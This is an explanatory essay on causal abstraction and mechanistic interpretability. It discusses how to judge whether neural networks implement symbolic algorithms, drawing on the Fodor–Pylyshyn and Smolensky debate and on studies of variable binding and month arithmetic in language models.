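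This is good evidence that variables found with linear translations carry information about unfamiliar cases, but it supports only part of Geiger and colleagues' view. The method needs the model's activations on each new input, so it can't show in advance which kinds of input will cause trouble. Huang and colleagues also didn't study further learning or try the powerful translations that let every algorithm pass, so we don't know whether those translations would have predicted less accurately.

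Huang and colleagues found that a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) isn't enough for a location to predict whether the model's answer is correct. On familiar inputs, locations with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relation disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some locations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues think the model easily computes the variables there whether or not its final answer is right. They suggest that if two locations have a similar IIA, researchers might prefer the one that predicts correctness better. That makes sense if the goal is to anticipate mistakes, but it could lead researchers to pass over a genuine variable because the mistakes happen later in the computation.

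### Simplicity and naturalness

One could also require the translation to be simple. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers tend to propose short, general algorithms, and that people and neural networks both seem to favour compact solutions when they learn. Some evidence also suggests that networks begin to generalise as algorithms gradually replace memorised answers. A system is therefore more likely to have learned a simple algorithm than a complicated one.

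But this is a reason to prefer simple algorithms, not simple translations. In the proof that every algorithm passes, the algorithm can be as short as we like because the complexity is in the translation. A fair measure would have to count the length of both. Even then, simplicity would be only a rough guide, since Llama's doubtful carry variable came from a linear map, while the "onion" networks need a non-linear one.

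Another option is to require that vehicles be *natural*, for which Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A property is natural, roughly, if the things that have it really resemble each other. Being made of copper is natural in this sense, unlike being made of either copper or wool. In the theorem's construction, the activation patterns that stand for "the first pair matches" may have nothing in common except that the translation groups them together.

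Geiger and colleagues object that this requirement goes beyond a theory of explanation based on control. But natural groupings matter for prediction, since a group whose members have nothing in common doesn't help predict new cases. In a network, the members of a natural group are presumably alike in that later layers respond to them in the same way. Which groupings are natural would then vary between systems, and Geiger and colleagues do expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

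### Information, use and misrepresentation

We could also require the vehicles to represent something by a standard that doesn't come only from the proposed algorithm. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three widely accepted criteria for representation into tests for language models. In one of her examples, BERT judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation assumes that BERT represents parts of speech.

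Geiger and colleagues take their conditions for representation from Harding. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, it must carry *information* about the property, the system must *use* that information, and *misrepresentation* must be possible. Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. A "pattern" is the set of activations for all the task's inputs, because the activations for a single input are informative only relative to a way of decoding them. She tests for information by training a probe on some inputs and trying it on others. If the probe's error is low, the *mutual information* between the activations and the property must be high, meaning that knowing the activations greatly reduces uncertainty about the property.

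Testing whether the network uses the information is harder. Ideally, we would remove the information, leave everything else in the activations unchanged, and see whether performance gets worse. But nobody knows how later layers decode the information. Harding therefore requires the intervention to reduce what every plausible probe can extract, and suggests that plausible probes are linear and no larger than they need to be.

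These limits count against the lookup table. The first pair matches for codes 0 to 3 and 12 to 15, and differs for the codes in between. A linear probe can only divide the codes at a single point, so it can't separate the matching codes from the others. If only linear probes count, the code doesn't represent whether the first pair matches. We can conclude this without comparing the table with either circuit. However, Harding regards both limits as open to revision.

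Nicholas Shea connects representation with generalisation. His *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003) proposed that clusters of activation patterns carry content in simple networks, and held that a useful division into vehicles must match causal processes inside the system. Geiger and colleagues cite his *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007) for the stronger view that we may attribute representations only when they play a pivotal role in how a network generalises. In Shea's later theory, as Harding describes it, a correlation carries usable information only if it isn't a coincidence, which we can tell by whether it extends to new cases. Harding argues that a probe's success on new inputs shows that the correlation does extend.

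A powerful probe or translation can weaken that argument. Sutter and colleagues' most complex translation generalised to new objects even when the network had random weights and couldn't do the task. Shea's condition is more useful if it requires the network itself to succeed on new inputs because of the proposed vehicle.

### An algorithm that almost fits

Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly. An *approximate abstraction* is one for which the two sides of the consistency equation are close instead of equal. If we average over interventions, we can measure how close they are by

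Σ P(i) · sim(τ(Run(L under i)), Run(H under ω(i)))

P(i) is the probability of intervention i, and sim measures the similarity of two high-level states from 0 to 1. If sim is 1 only for identical states, a score of 1 means the match is exact for every intervention with positive probability.

Suppose a network solves the equality task for three kinds of object, except that it treats the second pair as a match when that pair is (b, c). It then gives the wrong answer on 9 of the 81 inputs. The equality circuit gives the same output as the network 89% of the time, both on ordinary runs and when we swap B1 or B2. A messier circuit, whose second variable is 1 for matching pairs and also for (b, c), gives the same output as the network every time.

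Strictly speaking, the network implements the messier circuit, and on that description it correctly detects "the same, or b followed by c" and makes no mistake. To say that it *misrepresents* b and c as the same, we have to prefer the equality circuit, which is less accurate. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may be better for prediction in general. In this example, the messier circuit predicts the network's present behaviour better, and both circuits give the same predictions for any fourth kind of object. The equality circuit has an advantage only if further training will correct the mistake.

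Harding's account provides a standard of correctness from outside the algorithm. For her, a state is incorrect if it leads later steps to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks, which usually makes performance worse. A task comes with a measure of how good each output is, so if the task is equality, treating (b, c) as a match is an error. Harding stipulates the task. For a network trained only on equality, the training objective is an obvious choice of standard. Choosing the right standard is harder for language models, because they are trained in several stages with different objectives and can pick up further tasks from a prompt.

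*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the criteria makes claims about representation less general. It also argues that misrepresentation should not be a criterion, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. In the equality task, for example, a network that misrepresented both pairs would still give the right answer, because the two errors would cancel.

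A network can also give a wrong answer without misrepresenting anything. Suppose we give the thirteen-unit network the input (0,1,0,200). H1 and H2 are unequal, and so are H3 and H4, so B1 and B2 correctly represent that neither pair matches. But the output is 199 − 0.99·201 = 0.01, which means "not alike", so the mistake lies in the step that compares B1 and B2. Causal abstraction helps here because it lets us check each variable and each step separately.

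### Which inputs does the algorithm describe?

A researcher can limit the claim to certain inputs instead of choosing between an inaccurate algorithm and a messy one. The method in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, which found a missing variable in an earlier example, does this in four steps. Li and colleagues first discard the inputs that the network gets wrong, so that the method finds failures of the proposed algorithm rather than the network's mistakes. They then locate the variable, look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs can be swapped successfully in both directions, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group. In the example above, the first step removes all nine problem inputs, and the equality circuit fits the rest.

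Li and colleagues tested how well a proposed algorithm describes the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt described ten people doing things, such as John filling a cup with beer, and then asked a question like "Who filled a cup?". The algorithm finds the relevant person's position in the list and uses it to retrieve the name. Only 24% of pairs of inputs could be swapped in both directions, but the algorithm worked well for the first three positions and the last, and badly for those in between. When Li and colleagues selected new inputs in which the relevant person was in one of the first three positions or the last, 90% of swaps succeeded. Selecting inputs with a classifier based on the model's internal features raised this to 98%.

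The classifier is important because the groups consist of inputs whose swaps worked, which guarantees a high IIA on the original sample. Even a high IIA on new inputs can mean little if the swaps shouldn't change the answer. Li and colleagues also looked for a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city. IIA was only 14.3% overall but about 98% in two groups, one of mostly English-speaking cities and the other of mostly Spanish-speaking cities. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so activations with no influence on the answer would also get a high IIA. The position result is stronger because its group contains several positions, and a swap between them has to change the answer.

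### Is implementation still a matter of fact?

Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about implementation are closely tied to our explanatory aims. A researcher's aims determine which inputs, translations and errors she asks about, but they don't determine the answers. For example, whether the lookup table gives the right answer for (0,1,2,0) doesn't depend on why anyone wants to know. Geiger and colleagues' conclusion therefore differs from Searle's view that a wall runs WordStar only relative to an interpreter, though the two may sound alike.

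The aims do make it harder to speak of *the* algorithm a network runs. Someone who only wants to control the table on its original inputs can use either circuit, but someone who plans to retrain it shouldn't rely on either one, even if the two people agree on all the facts.

All such implementation claims are true under Geiger and colleagues' definition, and our aims determine only which are worth making. We could instead make generalisation part of the definition, which would be closer to ordinary usage. A psychologist who says a child uses the equality algorithm normally expects her to handle arrows too. Implementation would still be a matter of fact, but only relative to a range of new inputs that someone has to specify. The thirteen-unit network would implement the equality circuit for objects numbered 0 to 2, but not if the range also included 200.

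## Do neural networks implement classical symbolic algorithms?

The equality algorithm applies the same steps to any objects, a feature that cognitive scientists have long associated with symbols. In the 1980s, *connectionists*, who supported neural networks as models of the mind, challenged the established view that thinking consists of applying rules to symbols. Much of the argument was about whether a network that succeeds at such tasks is an alternative to a symbolic algorithm or just a way of running one, a question that causal abstraction makes partly testable.

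### The dispute in 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that people's abilities are *systematic*. Anyone who can think that Ann envies Bob can also think that Bob envies Ann. A *classical* theory explains this with two claims. The first is that mental representations have *constituents*, meaning parts that are themselves representations, so the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different order. The second is that mental processes are sensitive to this structure. For example, a single rule can turn "P and Q" into "P", whatever P and Q are.

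Fodor and Pylyshyn take both claims literally, so the constituents must correspond to physical states of the brain, and those states and their arrangement must cause the behaviour. This is stricter than abstraction-under-translation, under which the circuit M* implements the equality algorithm only because it has an idle variable.

Fodor and Pylyshyn agree with connectionists that a classical system could run on a neural network. Discovering that the brain's neurons form a network would therefore not settle their dispute, which is about how representations interact. They think connectionism is most tenable as a theory of how brains implement classical systems, and they attribute many of the supposed advantages of networks, such as speed and resistance to damage, to the implementation. As a rule of thumb for whether a property belongs to the implementation, they ask whether an ordinary computer's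 hardware has it too. For example, the VAX, a computer of the time, mostly ran serial programs even though nearly all its circuits were active at once.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) rejects the idea that networks merely implement symbolic programs. He accepts that networks and symbolic machines can simulate each other, but considers this irrelevant to his claim that no complete, formal and precise account of intuitive thought exists at the level of the concepts people consciously use. In the networks he has in mind, a concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, each unit takes part in many patterns, and only the units follow exact laws. On this view, symbolic models approximate networks roughly as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

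Smolensky expects a closer match when people consciously follow rules, as novices do with instructions. He says it would be a "genuine defeat" for his research programme if symbolic programs gave exact and complete accounts of what networks do.

### Exact, approximate or absent

In terms of causal abstraction, Fodor and Pylyshyn's position suggests that some symbolic algorithm is an exact abstraction of a systematic network, apart from noise and limits on memory. Smolensky's position suggests that the best symbolic algorithm is only an approximate abstraction, whatever symbols it uses. A more radical possibility is that no symbolic algorithm describes anything more than the network's inputs and outputs.

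An exact fit would support Fodor and Pylyshyn only if the algorithm's variables stood for concepts, because the network's own equations also describe it exactly, and Smolensky never denied that. The conclusion also depends on which translations between network and algorithm are permitted. If every reversible map is allowed, then by the theorem from an earlier section, almost any network that solves a task implements every symbolic algorithm for it, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would win the argument even if no one had found symbols in the network.

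Smolensky also allows for high-level descriptions that are precise but incomplete. An algorithm that fits a network exactly on some inputs and fails on others is one such description, so a single average score isn't enough to determine whether he or his opponents are right.

### Variables without constituents

Even an exact abstraction can leave out what makes a system classical. Suppose a network receives one of the expressions "A&A", "A&B", "B&A" and "B&B" and returns the letter on the left. It has four hidden units, one for each expression, and the unit for the current expression is 1 while the others are 0. The output for A adds the first two units, and the output for B adds the last two. This network resembles the connectionist machine that Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast with a classical one. We can label a unit "A&B", but it has no part that means A, and the label has no effect on the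 machine.

Yet the network implements an algorithm with separate variables for the left and right letters if we allow rotations. The left letter corresponds to half of (first + second − third − fourth), and the right letter to half of (first − second + third − fourth). Suppose we swap the left letter from "B&A" into "A&B":

| | Four hidden units | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "A&B" | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
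| Source, "B&A" | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base after the swap | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The network now returns B, as the algorithm does, and every other swap works too. But the classical rule also applies to new letters and to nested expressions such as "(A&B)&C", while this network needs a new unit for each new expression. With 100 letters, it would need 10,000 units just for the simple pairs. Having a unit for "A&B" also does not guarantee that the network has one for "B&A".

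A defender of networks could reply that the two rotated coordinates are constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't require the parts of an expression to be adjacent, or even to occupy smaller regions than the whole. But they do require the same physical relation to join parts at every depth of nesting. A causal model with a fixed list of variables covers expressions only up to some size, so it can't fully express this requirement. Researchers can come closer to testing the requirement by checking whether one representation works in several positions or tasks, and whether one component processes it in all of them.

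Chater and Oaksford (1990) object in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that structured representation can't be the main point of disagreement, because many connectionists had tried to build it into their networks. If they are right, Smolensky's question about exactness becomes more important. But building structure into a network is different from finding it in one trained only to perform a task.

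### A transformer that follows assignments

Programs store values under names, and looking up a name requires *variable binding*, or keeping track of which value belongs to which name. Some classicists have argued that a network that did this would only be implementing a classical architecture. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on 450,000 short programs to see how a network might learn variable binding.

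Each program has 16 assignments and a final query. Variable names are letters and values are single digits. If the program contains "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and the query is z, the answer is 8, reached in three steps. The chain leading to the answer has one to four steps, with each length equally common. Other chains are distractions, and some branch off from the relevant one.

Training went through three phases:

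| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | The answer is often the digit on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | up to more than 99.9% | How to find the answer on any line |

The shortcut in the second phase works because long chains tend to start early in these programs. When the answer was on the first line, the model was already right more than 90% of the time.

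Wu and colleagues then used interchange interventions on pairs of programs that differed only in the digit at the start of the relevant chain. They intervened at one position and layer at a time and checked whether the answer changed to the new digit. In most cases, the digit moved along the chain from the right-hand side of "b = 8" to the right-hand side of "q = b", and so on, mainly in layers 6 to 9. *Attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in a text, carried it from one link to the next. One head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model represents the digit similarly at different links.

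Wu and colleagues tested whether names and values had separate representations by selecting 10 directions that best predicted the digit and 26 that best predicted the name. Swapping only the digit directions had the intended effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. So the model's representation of an assignment seems to contain two parts that researchers can change separately, and the model uses the name to find the value. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn mean by constituents and structure-sensitive processes.

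But chain-following isn't an exact abstraction of the whole model. When the answer is on the first line and two or more steps away, the model's first layer sends the digit straight to the end of the program, a shortcut it learned in the second phase. The shortcut gives the right answer, so the model's behaviour doesn't reveal it. If the model always followed the chain, changing the value at a middle link would change the answer, but on these programs it presumably wouldn't. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism was built on top of the shortcut and overrides it only when necessary.

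The evidence is also weakest for the longest chains. With four steps, Wu and colleagues lost track of the digit after the second link, although the model still answered correctly. They mostly traced where the digit moves rather than testing a complete algorithm against the model, so it is unclear whether the missing 8% and 13% reflect poorly chosen directions or, as Smolensky's view requires, a real mismatch with the symbolic description.

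### Adding months as if they were numbers

Large language models learn from much messier data than these programs. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama represents the months in a circle, so a natural guess is that it finds the answer by moving six places round it. Small networks that learn only this kind of wrap-around addition do use circular representations to compute it.

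To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. Moving around a circle of twelve months gives the same answer, but the two algorithms have different intermediate variables. Addition distinguishes 3 from 15, while moving around the circle treats them as the same value because both mean March.

Feucht and colleagues first used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate the variables. Just before the block of hidden units in layer 18, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was above 95% for the month and the number of months to add. Immediately after that block, IIA for the month fell by about 80 points, and IIA for the answer reached 100%. Days of the week, hours and ordinary sums showed a similar pattern, so the researchers tried swapping between tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made Llama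 answer "February". Copying from "six months after August" into a sum produced 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps into sums never produced a month, and over 60% gave the predicted number, counting answers exactly 100 too high. Questions with totals of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, which is direct evidence against the circle.

The evidence here is stronger than for the carry variable in the previous section, which DAS-like methods found in the same model but which the model hardly depended on. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 hidden units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the block, that write to the answer's directions. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the block reduced it only to 86%. Success across tasks is also hard to explain as an accident of fitting, because the researchers had trained DAS separately on each task.

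At this level of detail, the algorithm looks like a program that calls the same addition routine for several purposes. The routine itself looks less symbolic. The 28 units form groups, and each group computes where the sum falls in a repeating cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, instead of adding digits and carrying. For 18 + 4, one group represents that the total is even and another that its last digit is 2. Feucht and colleagues call this base-10 addition because the cycles fit decimal numbers rather than months or weekdays. When they switched off the two units that distinguish odd from even, Llama gave more probability to neighbouring answers. Smolensky expected something like this, many small numerical operations that together do what a single symbolic step would.

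The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how Llama turns 14 into February. Many of the errors seem to occur in that last step. When the number of months to add was at most 12, Llama answered 82% of the questions correctly, and most of its mistakes were on questions that run past December. It also got some longer questions wrong, such as "Twenty months after October", but copying the result into an ordinary sum showed that it had reached the correct total, 30. The same was true in 63% of the interventions on months questions with wrong answers.

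### Symbols as a description of the problem

A symbolic system could also describe a task correctly without being the algorithm that a network or a person uses to perform it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* uses Marr's levels to argue that people's ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways is no longer evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level, since networks now do the same. In one study, for instance, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. But networks acquire these abilities from language, computer code and mathematics, all of which symbolic systems generate. The paper therefore places symbols at the computational level, where they describe the problem that networks and perhaps human minds approximately solve.

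This view has the advantage of predicting that people reason imperfectly. People let what they know about the world interfere with their judgement of whether an argument is logically valid, and language models do too. A purely symbolic model of reasoning needs some further explanation for this.

The variable-binding model illustrates that a description can be correct at the level of the task but not at the level of the method. In the second phase of training, the rules for assignments correctly described the model's task, but its method was mostly to copy a digit from an early line. By the end of training, the rules described much of its method as well. Adding months is addition that wraps round at 12, so anyone who inferred Llama's algorithm from the task would have expected the circle. Llama seems to use a different algorithm, which is also symbolic at a coarse level.

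*Whither symbols* asks for this kind of evidence, along with behavioural tests that are better at detecting symbols. It allows that networks may implement symbolic systems, but says that supporters of symbols at the algorithmic level now need either new sources of evidence or a deeper understanding of how networks produce these abilities. Two studies can't settle what networks do in general, let alone brains. One of them also trained its network on nothing but symbolic programs, which makes a symbolic solution more likely. But future results could favour each view in different ways:

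| View | What interventions should show | What errors should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Networks implement classical algorithms | Swaps of constituents succeed in new combinations and nested expressions, and the same components process them | They come from noise or from limits on memory and time |
| Symbolic algorithms only approximate networks | Swaps mostly succeed, but some failures remain however researchers refine the symbols | They depend on the input in ways that only the activations predict |
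| Symbols describe only the problem | No symbolic algorithm passes with restricted translations, although the answers are mostly right | They reflect the training data or shortcuts more than the steps of a symbolic algorithm |

The evidence so far fits the second row best for each model as a whole, because the symbolic algorithms don't capture everything the models do. Parts of each model fit the first row well. But the researchers haven't shown that the remaining failures would persist with a better symbolic algorithm. An algorithm with both a shortcut and a chain-following route might fit the variable-binding model much more closely, and its variables would still be names and digits. To support Smolensky's view, the failures would have to persist no matter what symbolic routes of this kind were added.

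### Does "mere" still mean anything?

Smolensky's paper gives a useful standard by which an implementation is "mere" only if the high-level description is exact. One can then predict high-level behaviour while ignoring everything below that level, just as a programmer can ignore a computer's transistors as long as they work. By this standard, Llama doesn't merely implement addition followed by conversion, since that algorithm never makes mistakes and Llama does.

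Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that behaviour always results from several interacting causes, of which symbol manipulation is only one, so facts about the hardware can explain errors without changing the algorithm. A till that drops a digit whenever the voltage falls still adds by carrying. This reply works well for errors that have nothing to do with the numbers, but it is less convincing for errors that depend on what the system is representing, as Llama's do when the answer goes past December. If all of these errors were classified as hardware faults, any algorithm could be defended against any evidence.

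The algorithm is still useful when such errors have low-level explanations. Researchers needed a variable for the total to tell that Llama had added October and twenty months correctly. They can use the algorithm to find which step probably went wrong, then should be able to find out why by looking at the units. In the variable-binding model, the shortcut is easy to state in symbols, but explaining why the model has it requires facts about the training programs and how the model learned.

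"Mere implementation" can therefore still describe a network accurately for particular inputs and questions, when the symbolic algorithm predicts everything someone wants to know about them. But the description doesn't imply that psychologists can leave the network to engineers, which is the advice Fodor and Pylyshyn's critics took from it. A psychologist who wants to predict a learner's mistakes, or what it will learn first, may need to study the network even if the learner ends up following the rules.
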